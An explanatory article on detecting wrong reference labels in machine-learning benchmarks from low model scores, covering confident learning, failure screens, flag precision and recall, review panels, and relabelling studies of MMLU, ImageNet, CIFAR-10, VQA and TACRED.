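# Using Low Model Scores to Find Errors in Reference Labels, and How Well It Works

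## What a low score against a reference label can mean

Datasets that test AI models store an answer for every item, called the reference label or, in exam-style tests, usually the answer key. A scoring program marks a model right or wrong by comparing its reply with this label. People write the labels, or the rules that generate them, and they make mistakes. To find these mistakes, researchers check the labels of items on which models score badly.

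A high-school biology question shows why the check is necessary. It comes from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions that developers have long used to compare language models. It asks which of four events is a biotic factor (one that comes from living things) that could change how fast a population grows: a volcanic eruption, a melting glacier, the destruction of the ozone layer or a sudden drop in the animals' food supply. Only the food supply involves living things, but the answer key gives the ozone layer, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) classes this as an error in the key.

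In the course forum thread *Can anyone please help with this bio ap question?* (2021), a student asked why they had lost the mark for the same question. Both people who replied chose the food supply. But the student hadn't said which option they picked, so readers can't tell whether the student or the answer key was wrong. A researcher who has only a list of model scores has much the same trouble telling whether the model or the reference label is wrong.

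From here on, a wrong label means a reference label that is incorrect by the standard a given study applies, such as a vote among experts or a fresh round of labelling. A flag marks an item that models score badly on, so that someone checks its label. The review panel is the people who judge the flagged items. In a careful study, they also receive a control sample of unflagged items mixed in with the flagged ones.

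### Four causes of a low score

A low score usually means the model is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, describes a hand check of every multiple-choice exam question that at most one model had answered correctly. The check found two errors, both in the answer key of a high-school statistics exam. In one of them, the key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred back to other questions and made no sense alone.

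The test set-up can also cause misses that reveal little about what a model knows. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.0% when its replies were limited to 256 tokens (word pieces), because the limit cut off more than half of them. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 90.3%. Anyone who flagged the misses from the short run would have sent reviewers many correct labels.

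The label may instead be wrong, as in the biology question. Some wrong labels are slips by whoever wrote the key. Others arise mechanically. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) traced many of these to labelling rules that put an answer's form above its substance, and to errors that one dataset had copied from an older one. A borderline case is a probability question, found by Song and Park, in which a spreadsheet program had turned the fractions into dates, so that the right answer, 1/6, appears as "6-Jan". The key still marks the option that held the right answer, but no option is correct as written.

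A third possibility is a disputed label, where competent people disagree and nobody can show that one answer is right. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) looks for these in VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers each. The most common answer becomes the official one, and Guo counts it as disputed when fewer than half of the ten people gave it. By this definition, 19% of the 50,000 sampled questions had disputed answers, though a disputed answer may still be the best one available. *From Small to Large* (2026) includes a medical exam question that may also be disputed. All twelve models chose to assess the patient and summon help, but the answer in the key is to check the pulse. No clinician has ruled on it, and the question may just be damaged, since two of its options are cut short.

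Finally, the model and the label may both be right and the grader wrong. A grader error occurs when the scoring program, or a language model doing the scoring, fails to recognise a correct answer and marks it wrong. *Logical AI OS* (2026) reports an audit of a program that checked whether replies followed instructions about their structure. Of 94 verdicts that a reply had broken an instruction, an AI auditor judged 49 to be the program's own measurement errors. For example, the program had failed to recognise numbered lists as lists. Language models grade simple answers more reliably. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, an AI grader and a set of exact matching rules disagreed on only 483 of 70,431 replies with whole-number answers, and the AI grader was stricter in just 132 of those. Such rates depend heavily on the kind of answer, so it makes sense to read some of the raw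 replies before convening a panel of experts.

### The signals that raise a flag

All four causes look the same in a table of scores. Researchers have tried several ways to get more information from the models than a single score.

A single model's wrong answer is the easiest sign of a label error to collect, since every test run produces wrong answers. It is also the least reliable, because most models get many correctly labelled items wrong.

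A model's probabilities carry more information, because a researcher can use them to rank items instead of sorting them into two groups. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, compare several scores based on these probabilities. Self-confidence is the probability that the model gives to the reference label. The normalised margin is that probability minus the probability of the likeliest other option. A lower value of either score makes the label more suspect. For the biology question, which comes from *high school biology*, a file of one language model's answers to part of MMLU, the model gives a probability of 0.14 to the reference label, the ozone layer, and 0.33 to the food supply. The self-confidence is therefore 0.14 and the margin is −0.19.

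Another question in the same file has almost the same scores, but its label is right. It asks which of four statements about hormones is false, and the key is that insulin decreases the storage of glycogen, which is false. The model gave the key 0.13 and another option 0.31, a margin of −0.18. A reviewer working down the ranking would find the two questions side by side and could not tell from their scores which label was wrong.

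Still, low probability is a useful signal on average. Kuan and Mueller tested it on image datasets for which they had the true labels. In one relabelled version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the 100 images with the lowest self-confidence were mislabelled about 11 times as often as images in the dataset as a whole. When they ranked images by the model's general uncertainty, without regard to the label, this fell to about 6 times. The signal therefore seems to come mostly from the model's conflict with the label, and less from its uncertainty. Combining several models gave the best results overall. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to text. They average the probabilities of four language models under four different prompts, and flag an item only when the average puts high confidence in a different label.

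Several models may also miss the same item. A failure screen keeps only the items that every model in a set gets wrong. This removes misses specific to one model, but it keeps questions that are too hard for all of them, and Guo points out that a screen cannot distinguish these from wrong labels. On a large image set, however, the share of wrong labels did rise as the screen became stricter.

A low score seems to be stronger evidence of a label error when the models all give the same other answer, since wrong answers to a question that is merely hard might be expected to vary. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looks for this pattern in MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), every readable answer from three models was the same option, and that option was not the reference label. However, the models also tend to make the same mistakes.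 When two of them were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of questions to estimate agreement by chance. Agreement among the three models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), in a discussion of models that translate computer code, explains that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they share training data and default habits. Disagreement between them is much better evidence that an item is worth checking. When checking labels, this means that a misconception shared by all the models would make them unanimously reject a correct label, which would look like the strongest sign of a label error.

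A researcher can also ask a language model whether a label is correct. Because this AI judge reads the question, it can catch defects that no pattern of scores would reveal, such as a garbled option. However, it has much the same training data as the other models. Land and Bikel used an AI judge to decide which of their flagged labels were wrong, so their results partly measure how much models agree with one another. An AI judge can flag additional labels, but it is a poor substitute for the panel that checks the flags.

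### Flag precision and flag recall

Flag precision and flag recall measure how well a flagging rule works. Flag precision is the share of flagged items whose label proves wrong on review. Flag recall is the share of all wrong labels in the dataset that the rule flags. The base error rate is the share of all labels in the dataset that are wrong.

The three are linked by simple counting. Take a dataset of N items with base error rate π. It contains πN wrong labels. If the flags have recall c, they catch cπN of them. If the rule flags a share f of all items, there are fN flags. Dividing the wrong labels caught by the number of flags gives

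flag precision = cπN / fN = πc / f,

that is, the base error rate times flag recall, divided by the share of items flagged. Guo uses the same formula for failure screens. It follows that flags beat a random draw only when c is larger than f, in other words when the rule catches a larger share of the wrong labels than of the items in general.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, of which 50 are mislabelled, a base error rate of 5%. A single model gives an answer that differs from the label on 190 of the 950 correctly labelled items and 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones. A stricter rule flags an item only when many models agree on the same answer and that answer differs from the label. It flags 10 of the correctly labelled items and 20 of the mislabelled ones.

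| | One model misses | Many models agree on another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Well-labelled items flagged | 190 | 10 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 45 | 20 |
| All flags | 235 | 30 |
| Flag precision | 19% | 67% |
| Flag recall | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong labels left unflagged | 5 | 30 |

The formula gives the same precision, 0.05 × 0.90 / 0.235 = 0.19 for the single model and 0.05 × 0.40 / 0.030 = 0.67 for the agreement rule. With the single model, reviewers read about five items for every wrong label they find. With the agreement rule, they read 1.5 but leave 30 wrong labels in place. Which rule is better depends on the purpose. Kuan and Mueller argue that precision matters more in large datasets, since nobody will review even 1% of several million items by hand. Someone correcting a test of 1,000 questions may well prefer the single model, even though it means reading more items.

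Precision also depends on how many of the dataset's labels are wrong, so a high figure from a dataset with many errors does not carry over to one with few. If only 10 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, and both rules flagged wrong and correct labels at the same rates as before, the single model's precision would fall from 19% to about 4%, and the agreement rule's from 67% to about 28%.

A small study by Song and Park illustrates the trade-off. They replaced the wrong options in each question with city names, which should make the keyed answer stand out, and flagged the questions that models still got wrong. The biology question was among them, because models did not choose the ozone layer even when the other options were Paris, Seoul and Tokyo. Song and Park then compared their flags with MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU that experts had checked. Of the 373 questions that appeared in both sets,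 the experts considered 9 flawed. The city test flagged 2 questions, both flawed, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 22%. Adding the flags of an AI judge raised the total to 11, of which 4 were flawed, so precision fell to 36% and recall doubled to 44%. With only 9 flawed questions, finding one more would raise recall by 11 points, so these figures show little more than the direction of the trade-off.

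### How a review panel tests the flags

Outside such examples, nobody knows in advance which labels are wrong. The usual procedure is to give the flagged items to a review panel and count how often it rejects the reference label. This count is hard to interpret on its own because reviewers make mistakes, may apply a different standard from the people who wrote the labels, and tend to find faults when asked to look for them.

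In the example above, suppose the panel rejects every wrong label but also one sound label in ten. Among the single model's 235 flags, it rejects the 45 wrong labels and 19 sound ones, or 27%, although the true precision is 19%. The control sample reveals this error because the panel rejects about 10% of those items too. If reviewers err equally often in both groups, subtracting the control rate and rescaling recovers the true precision: (0.27 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.19. This assumption is probably too optimistic, since flagged items tend to be harder and reviewers are likely to err more often on them.

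The useful measure is the gap between how often the panel agrees with the reference on flagged items and how often it agrees on control items. A wide gap means the flags carry information about the labels. If the panel rejects the labels in both groups at about the same rate, the flags have added nothing, even if that rate is high.

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of this design in *BioEVAL*, using a bioengineering test of 380 multiple-choice questions. They took the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models answered correctly (three models at most) and 20 that all 21 answered correctly, and shuffled them into one list. Experts from seventeen research groups voted to retain, revise or remove the questions in their own field. The votes led to changes for 16 of the 20 hard questions and 5 of the 20 easy ones, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0012).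 Of the individual votes on the hard questions, 36% were to keep them as they were, compared with 78% for the easy ones.

Experts wanted changes to 80% of the flagged items, but they also wanted changes to a quarter of the easy questions, which every model got right. The 80% is also not strictly the precision of the flags, because a vote to revise covers unclear wording as well as a wrong key. Reviewers often blamed vague superlatives such as "least important", or said that a question had more than one defensible answer.

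The choice of control items matters too. Ye and colleagues compared the two extremes of their test, which is a good way to find out whether a signal exists, but nobody reviewed the remaining 340 questions, so the flag's recall can't be estimated from their study. Estimating recall requires a large control sample drawn at random from all the unflagged items. In the worked example, the agreement rule leaves 30 wrong labels among 970 unflagged items, so a random control sample of 100 would contain about three of them, which is enough for only a very rough estimate of recall.

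The panel's verdict is also more reliable if the reviewers see neither the reference label nor the model's answer, because they may defer to the label or to a confident model answer. Nahum and colleagues' two reviewers, both authors of the paper, received the items in shuffled order without the original or model labels, and worked independently before discussing their differences. However, they reviewed only the items where the models disagreed with the original labels, which introduces another bias. Ye and colleagues hid the models' performance and the group each question came from, but do not report whether the experts could see the reference labels.

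Blinding takes time because a reviewer who cannot see the key has to work out the answer. This may take a minute for a question about a short passage of text, but it can take hours for a PhD-level question, which makes it more tempting to show the reviewer the key and ask whether it looks right.

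## Image test sets: pictures that every classifier gets wrong

Much of the early work on finding wrong labels with models used pictures, partly because a reviewer can check most pictures at a glance. The best-studied set is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. Its makers searched the web for each class name and asked crowd workers whether the resulting pictures showed the object. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, point out that a label can look plausible when a worker considers it alone, but much less plausible when compared with the other 999.

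One ImageNet photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper", but the snake is a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Researchers usually test models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, because the labels of its official test set are not public. Nobody can trace that many images to their sources.

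### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) combined several older ideas into one procedure for choosing which labels to check. The oldest, from Angluin and Laird (1988), treats label mistakes as random, with a probability that depends only on the item's true class. The procedure needs only the reference labels and a model's probabilities for each item.

The researchers first get probabilities for items that the model did not see in training, because a model trained on a mislabelled picture may have learned the mistake. They split the data into four parts, train on three, predict labels for the fourth, and repeat until every item has a prediction.

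Next, each class gets its own threshold. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability the model gives to "dog" over all items labelled dog. This allows for a model that tends to give higher probabilities to some classes than to others.

The third step is a table that counts items by their given label and their likely label. An item's likely label is "dog" if its probability for "dog" reaches the dog threshold. If an item reaches the thresholds of several classes, its likely label is the most probable of them, and if it reaches none, it stays out of the table. For example, if the thresholds are 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs, a picture labelled fox with a dog probability of 0.85 counts as "labelled fox, likely dog". With probabilities of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for fox, the picture would stay out of the table, whereas a method that flags every disagreement between the label and the model's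 top prediction would flag it.

For 200 invented pictures, the table might look like this:

| | Likely fox | Likely dog | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labelled fox | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| 100 labelled dog | 4 | 76 | 20 |

Scaling each row up to its full 100 pictures gives an estimate of 20 dogs among the "foxes" and 5 foxes among the "dogs", so 25 wrong labels in all. A researcher can then flag the 19 pictures in the two mismatched cells, or use the estimate and flag the 25 pictures with the lowest normalised margins.

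Northcutt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this procedure finds all the wrong labels and no others. Roughly, the model's probabilities must never be far enough off to put an item on the wrong side of a threshold, and the chance of each labeling mistake must depend only on the item's true class. The second condition allows for people mistaking leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs. It can't be quite right, though, since a blurred photo of a leopard is surely easier to mislabel than a sharp one. Real models also put some items on the wrong side of a threshold, which is why people have to check the flagged items.

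### Ten test sets and a crowd of reviewers

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the margin version to ten widely used datasets of pictures, text and sound. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to review the flags. The workers saw a random sample of the flags for the two largest datasets and every flag for the other eight.

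Five workers independently reviewed each flagged image. They saw it next to examples of the given class and of the class the model predicted, and chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the given label, the researchers counted that label as an error.

| Dataset | Content | Flags reviewed | Labels rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 15% |
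| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 90% |

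The workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels on average, but the rate ranged from 15% to 90%, with CIFAR-10 near the bottom. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise reports that the errors confident learning picks out on CIFAR-10 do not match well with the ones people recognise.

These shares also depend on what counts as an error. Of the 2,916 rejected ImageNet labels, 597 were incomplete but not false, because most workers saw both objects in the picture. Workers reached no majority on another 598. Counting only the remaining 1,721, where a majority found that the labeled object was absent, lowers the share of flagged labels that were errors from 54% to 32%. The effect is larger for the film reviews. Workers agreed that a review had the opposite sentiment in only 173 cases. They reached no majority on the other 552, which look more like disputed labels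 than wrong ones.

The workers spent about five seconds on each picture, and the whole exercise cost $1,623. But they could see the model's top answer, and it sometimes misled them. For example, one picture of a camel spider was labeled "tick", and the workers accepted the model's answer, "scorpion", which is also wrong.

Northcutt and colleagues therefore ran a second review of ImageNet with a control sample. Three of them, helped by an experienced data labeller, checked one flagged and one unflagged picture from each class, 1,934 in total because 66 classes had no flagged pictures. The reviewers did not know which pictures were flagged, and they spent more than a minute on each label. They rejected 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. On the same flagged pictures, they rejected 386 labels and the crowd rejected 453.

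The gap between the rejection rates for flagged labels (41%) and unflagged ones (16%) is good evidence that the flags are informative. But recall is low, because 89% of ImageNet's pictures had no flag. Wrong labels with a flag make up about 4.5% of the whole set (11% × 41%) and wrong labels without one about 14% (89% × 16%), so the flags catch only about a quarter of the wrong labels. If only labels for absent objects count as wrong, the rejection rates are 28% and 7%, recall rises to about a third, and the base error rate is about 9%. These figures are rough because taking one flag per class gives too much weight to classes with few flags.

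### Relabelling all of ImageNet, twice

Measuring recall properly takes a trusted verdict on every picture, flagged or not. Two teams have produced one for ImageNet's validation images.

Beyer and colleagues made the first, called ReaL. They had six image models propose labels, then asked five crowd workers per picture whether each proposed object was present. If all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without asking anyone. This halved the number of pictures the workers had to check, to 24,889, but a wrong label that all six models shared would have stayed in place. Models had improved so much since 2012 that two of them scored 90.5% against the new labels, while the original ImageNet labels scored 90.0%.

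Volkov and colleagues made the second, ReImageNet, from scratch. Seven annotators trained in-house drew boxes around the objects a person would notice on first viewing. They worked through related classes together, so that the same person saw easily confused ones side by side, and they looked up unfamiliar species. The class definitions and guidelines had to be revised repeatedly as new edge cases turned up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

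### What 66 classifiers all get wrong

With these relabellings, Guo could test failure screens on far more images than any review panel could check. Guo's motive was that when models become too good for a test, its makers often build a harder one from the items that models still fail, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did with exam questions. If many of those failures come from wrong labels, many items in the harder test will be wrongly labelled.

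Guo ran 103 public classifiers on the 50,000 pictures and used 66 of them, ordinary supervised models trained on ImageNet's own labels, to build the screens. A label counted as wrong if ReImageNet's annotators had found no object of that class, or of a duplicate class, in the picture, so a label that names one of several objects counts as correct. The base error rate is 11.1%, excluding the 2% of pictures on which the annotators were unsure.

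The share of wrong labels rises steadily as the screen becomes stricter. The recall figures below follow from Guo's counts.

| Pictures flagged when | Number | Flag precision | Flag recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| one ResNet-50 misses | about 12,000 | 28% | 59% |
| at least 40 of 66 miss | 7,303 | 38% | about 50% |
| at least 50 of 66 miss | 5,735 | 42% | about 44% |
| all 66 miss | 1,892 | 61% | 21% |

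ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier of moderate accuracy. Pictures whose labels it fails to predict are 2.5 times as likely as the average picture to be mislabeled. Among pictures whose labels all 66 models fail to predict, between 60% and 63% are mislabeled, depending on how unsure cases are counted.

Most of the remaining 39% are not what a test builder would want either. Another 26% of these pictures have a correct label but show several objects, so a model may have named a different one. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model identifies correctly, and these are the hard pictures that such a screen is meant to find.

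Because the screen is strict, it misses most of the wrong labels. Recall equals precision times the flagged share, divided by the base error rate. The screen flags 3.75% of the pictures with a clear verdict, so its recall is 0.61 × 0.0375 / 0.111, or about 0.21. It finds about 1,100 of some 5,400 wrong labels.

The screen misses a wrong label if even one of the 66 classifiers predicts it. This happens for four-fifths of the wrong labels, and ResNet-50 alone predicts 41% of them. For example, when a sidewinder is labeled as a viper that looks just like it, a classifier may well predict the wrong label too.

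Instead of using the all-or-nothing rule, a builder could rank the pictures by the average probability that the 66 models assign to the reference label. Guo tried this and selected the lowest-ranked pictures, taking as many as the strictest screen had flagged. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% of the pictures flagged by the screen, and the two selections shared 77% of their pictures. The screen is therefore, in effect, a label-error detector. The ranking is probably more convenient for correcting a dataset, because reviewers can start with the lowest-ranked pictures and continue until they run out of time.

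### A curve that predicts precision

Requiring more models to fail makes a screen stricter, and so does requiring one model to fail on several random crops of the picture. Guo found that both methods give about the same precision for the same number of flags. This suggested fitting a curve that predicts precision from the flagged share alone.

The curve is a power law for recall. If f is the share of pictures flagged, then recall is approximately A × f^β, and the precision formula turns this into

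flag precision = π × A × f^(β − 1),

where π is the base error rate, as before. For screens that add more models, the fit gives A = 1.48 and β = 0.58. Each time the number of flags halves, precision then rises by about a third (a factor of 1.34) and recall falls by about a third (a factor of 0.67). For screens that add more crops of the picture, precision grows faster, by a factor of 1.49 per halving.

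The curve closely predicted the precision of a rule that was not used to fit it. ImageNet-D, a test set of computer-generated pictures, includes only pictures that four particular models all misclassified. The same rule flags 10.8% of ImageNet's validation images. At that rate, the curve gives a recall of 1.48 × 0.108^0.58, or about 0.41, which implies a precision of 41.5%. The measured precision was 41.4%.

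The curve also held for other kinds of model. Guo had held back 22 image–text models, which match pictures to written class names without training on ImageNet's labels, and 14 models with much larger training sets. On 394 screens built from these two families, the predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Assuming that screening changes nothing, or that every wrong label gets flagged, would be off by 29 points or more, but these are weak baselines. A simple rule fitted to the same data was off by 6 to 7 points. All these tests used the same 50,000 pictures, so they show that the curve holds for new models but provide little evidence about new datasets.

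The prediction fits less well when a screen gives each picture more chances to be classified correctly. ImageNet-Hard kept pictures that the image–text model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Of the validation images this rule flags, 53.6% have wrong labels, against a predicted 47.3%. Precision also grows more slowly as crops are added, rising by a factor of 1.24 per halving. This is probably because a tight crop sometimes frames a small object that resembles the wrong label, so CLIP agrees with that label and the picture isn't flagged.

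The curve greatly overestimates precision when models may choose from only some of the classes. ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Guo applied the same rule to the validation images of those classes and measured a precision of 24.1%, where the curve predicted 60.4%. A model limited to 200 answers can't confuse a picture with anything in the other 800 classes, so it makes far fewer mistakes. But the restriction removes mistakes on correct and wrong labels at about the same rate, so recall falls as fast as the number of flags and precision barely changes. On the curve, a small number of flags corresponds to a strict screen, so the predicted precision is too high. When Guo allowed all 1,000 answers, the rule flagged three times as many pictures, 28% of them mislabelled, and the prediction was within 4 points.

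On CIFAR-10 the curve errs in the other direction, predicting lower precision than the screens achieved. Each of the 10,000 test pictures has about 50 human votes, and the most common vote differs from the label on only 0.8% of the pictures. The strictest screens flagged between 13 and 36 pictures, and about half of those had wrong labels (7 of 13 in one case). The curve was off by 10.1 points on average. Wrong labels are about as easy to catch on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, since a typical single model disagrees with about half of them in both sets. Precision is higher on CIFAR-10 because good models almost never misclassify its correctly labelled pictures, which means fewer false alarms, whereas on ImageNet they still make mistakes on crowded scenes and closely related species.

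This also helps explain why the 2021 study's flags did so poorly on CIFAR-10. They came from a single network of an older type. Kuan and Mueller found that a model's accuracy clearly affects how well it finds wrong labels. Guo found the same pattern on ImageNet, where 18% of the misses of AlexNet, a model from 2012, fall on wrong labels, compared with 42% for the most accurate of the 66 models.

The curve's last failure, on ImageNet-V2, is harder to explain. ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Among the pictures that one ResNet-50 missed, the predicted and measured shares of wrong labels were almost identical, at 27%. Among the 726 pictures that all 66 classifiers missed, the curve predicted 46% wrong labels, but an independent human relabelling found 67%. When two AI judges decided which labels were wrong, the measured share was 53%,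 and a slightly different fit of the curve predicted 58%. Whether the curve is too low or too high on this set depends on who checks the labels. Anyone who wants to know a screen's precision on a new dataset will have to review a sample of its flags.

The pattern seems to extend beyond classification. In VQA v2, the set of questions about pictures, 19% of the official answers are disputed. Guo scored six models against the official answers. Typically, 44% of the questions that a given model failed had a disputed answer, compared with 66% of those that all six failed. The ImageNet curve predicted such shares to within 1.6 points on average. One question that every model failed was why an animal's stripe looks the way it does. The official answer is "photoshop", which one person in ten gave.

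A model that answers like most people will fail whenever the official answer is a minority view, which makes this result less surprising. The fit also depends on the scoring rule. When Guo accepted any answer that at least three of the ten people had given, the curve's average error grew to 7.9 points.

Human review can offset the increase in label errors that comes from selecting items a model gets wrong. AdVQA includes only questions that a model answered incorrectly and that other people judged answerable from the picture. Guo expected more disputed answers in AdVQA than in VQA v2 but found fewer (10.5% against 19.2%).

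### Checking the checkers

All the precision figures for ImageNet depend on the relabellings, but ReaL and ReImageNet differ on whether to reject 14% of the labels. Both reject 3,008 labels, ReImageNet alone rejects another 2,402, and ReaL alone rejects another 4,448. Only about three in ten of the labels rejected by at least one relabelling are rejected by both.

The main finding still holds with ReaL as the standard. The base error rate is then 15.7% and the strictest screen has a precision of 69%, so the enrichment is somewhat weaker but still large. The exact percentages are less reliable, because ReaL's crowd workers could choose only from labels that models had proposed, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the model suggestions shown to their annotators may have influenced them. If people tend to defer to models, both relabellings will overstate how often the original label is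 wrong when models disagree with it.

People may also be right to defer to the model. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which trained annotators looked again at hard pictures where their answers differed from those of the language model GPT-4o. In about half of the cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

Guo also needed verdicts for pictures that nobody had relabelled, and used two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A label counted as wrong only if both rejected it. Where human verdicts existed, the share of wrong labels that the judges caught varied widely:

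| Pictures | Precision of the judges | Recall of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet validation images | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Validation images that eight classifiers all miss | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Validation images that the ImageNet-Hard rule flags | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard itself | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The judges were nearly useless on ImageNet-A. They rejected 4.0% of the labels in a sample of 600. A human volunteer, who saw no model answers, labelled 200 of those pictures and was able to decide on 140. The volunteer found wrong labels on 14 of the 140, of which the judges had caught one.

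The volunteer's figure of 10% is uncertain. On test pictures with known answers, the volunteer never rejected a correct label but missed 4 of 14 wrong ones. The true share could also be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on the 60 undecided pictures. A different method also suggests that the judges' 4.0% is too low. Volkov and colleagues counted how often two strong models agreed on an answer other than the label, subtracted the rate at which such agreement was mistaken on ImageNet, and concluded that at least 5.8% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong.

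If 10% is about right, the share of wrong labels is no higher in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet as a whole, even though its makers built it from a model's failures. After the screen, they had people pick out clear pictures of single objects. This step may have removed most of the errors the screen collected, much as with AdVQA.

ImageNet-Hard's labels were less accurate. Half of its 10,980 pictures are from ImageNet, so ReImageNet's verdicts apply to them directly. By those verdicts, 32% of these pictures have no correct answer among those the test accepts, even though the test's makers had already removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels.

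### What corrected labels change

A third of the answers in ImageNet-Hard are wrong, so correcting them could change the scores a great deal, depending on what happens to the old labels.

Guo first rescored the ImageNet half leniently, giving a model credit for naming either the original label or any object that ReImageNet's annotators found. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, a gain of 8.0 points. Strict scoring accepts only objects that are really in the picture and leaves out pictures that contain nothing from the 1,000 classes. On the remaining pictures, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. This 1.0-point gain could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2.

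Lenient scoring can only add points, while strict scoring also removes points that a model earned by repeating a wrong label. Under strict scoring, the best model gained about 9 points by getting credit for 26% of the pictures it had originally got wrong, but lost about 8 on 13% of those it had originally got right. The lenient figure therefore greatly overstates how much the wrong labels had lowered the model's score. The order of the models hardly changed under strict scoring, and none of the top ten moved by more than two places.

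Models often name an object that isn't in the picture but is in the label, probably because of how they were trained. ImageNet's makers labelled the training pictures in the same way as the validation pictures, so a classifier can learn the labelling habits as well as the objects. Beyer and colleagues found a clear sign of this in pictures with several correct answers. A photograph labelled "desktop computer" usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct names at random would match the label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time.

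Northcutt and colleagues found the same with labels that were plainly wrong. They tested 34 models on 1,428 ImageNet pictures for which crowd workers had agreed on a correction. NASNet-large repeated the original wrong label most often, on 20% of the pictures, and came 29th when the models were scored against the corrected labels. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, repeated the wrong label on 7% and rose from last place to first. The reversal probably exaggerates the advantage of small models, because every correction was a label that a ResNet-50 had predicted, and ResNet-18 has a similar design. On ImageNet as a whole, removing the errors left the ranking largely unchanged.

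These learned mistakes are the hardest label errors to find with low scores, because a model that repeats a wrong label doesn't score low on it. Adding more classifiers with the same training to a failure screen makes this worse, because the screen misses a wrong label if even one classifier repeats it. Models that learned from other data may be more useful. When Volkov and colleagues replaced the old labels with their own, which accept any of the objects in a picture, the score of EVA-02, the strongest ImageNet-trained classifier they tested, rose by only 0.05 points. The scores of three general-purpose models that read both text and pictures rose by 5 to 6 points, so many of their apparent mistakes were due to incomplete or wrong labels.

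## Text classification: language models against crowd and expert labels

Large language models can label a sentence by following a written instruction, so they don't need to be trained on the dataset being checked. Before these models were good enough, researchers had to look for wrong labels with classifiers trained on that dataset, and such classifiers learn its label errors.

### TACRED: 49 models and a control sample

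TACRED is a set of 106,264 sentences for relation extraction, the task of working out how two people or things in a sentence are connected. Each sentence has two marked phrases. The label is one of 41 relations, such as a person's employer or city of birth, or "no relation". Crowd workers chose the labels, and when the dataset's makers checked 300 random sentences, they judged 93.3% of the labels correct. By 2020, however, the best models had stalled at an F1 score of about 71.5 out of 100. (F1 falls both when a model misses relations and when it reports false ones.)

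In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) asked how many of the remaining errors came from the labels. They ran 49 models on the development and test sets and flagged every sentence that at least half of the models got wrong. This rule is much looser than a failure screen and flagged 1,923 of the 15,509 test sentences, or 12%. As a control, they randomly drew up to 20 sentences per relation from those that at least 39 models got right.

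The reviewers had training in linguistics and had practised on 500 sentences. Two of them independently labelled each sentence from a list that included the original label and the models' answers but did not identify which was which. A third reviewer settled disagreements and could consider the original label.

| | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sentences | about 3,090 | 1,923 |
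| Labels changed among flagged sentences | 52.1% | 49.9% |
| Control sentences | about 565 | 427 |
| Labels changed among control sentences | 8.1% | 8.9% |

Some of the errors were obvious. For example, the crowd labeled Havana as Alan Gross's city of residence, based on a sentence about his arrest at the Havana airport.

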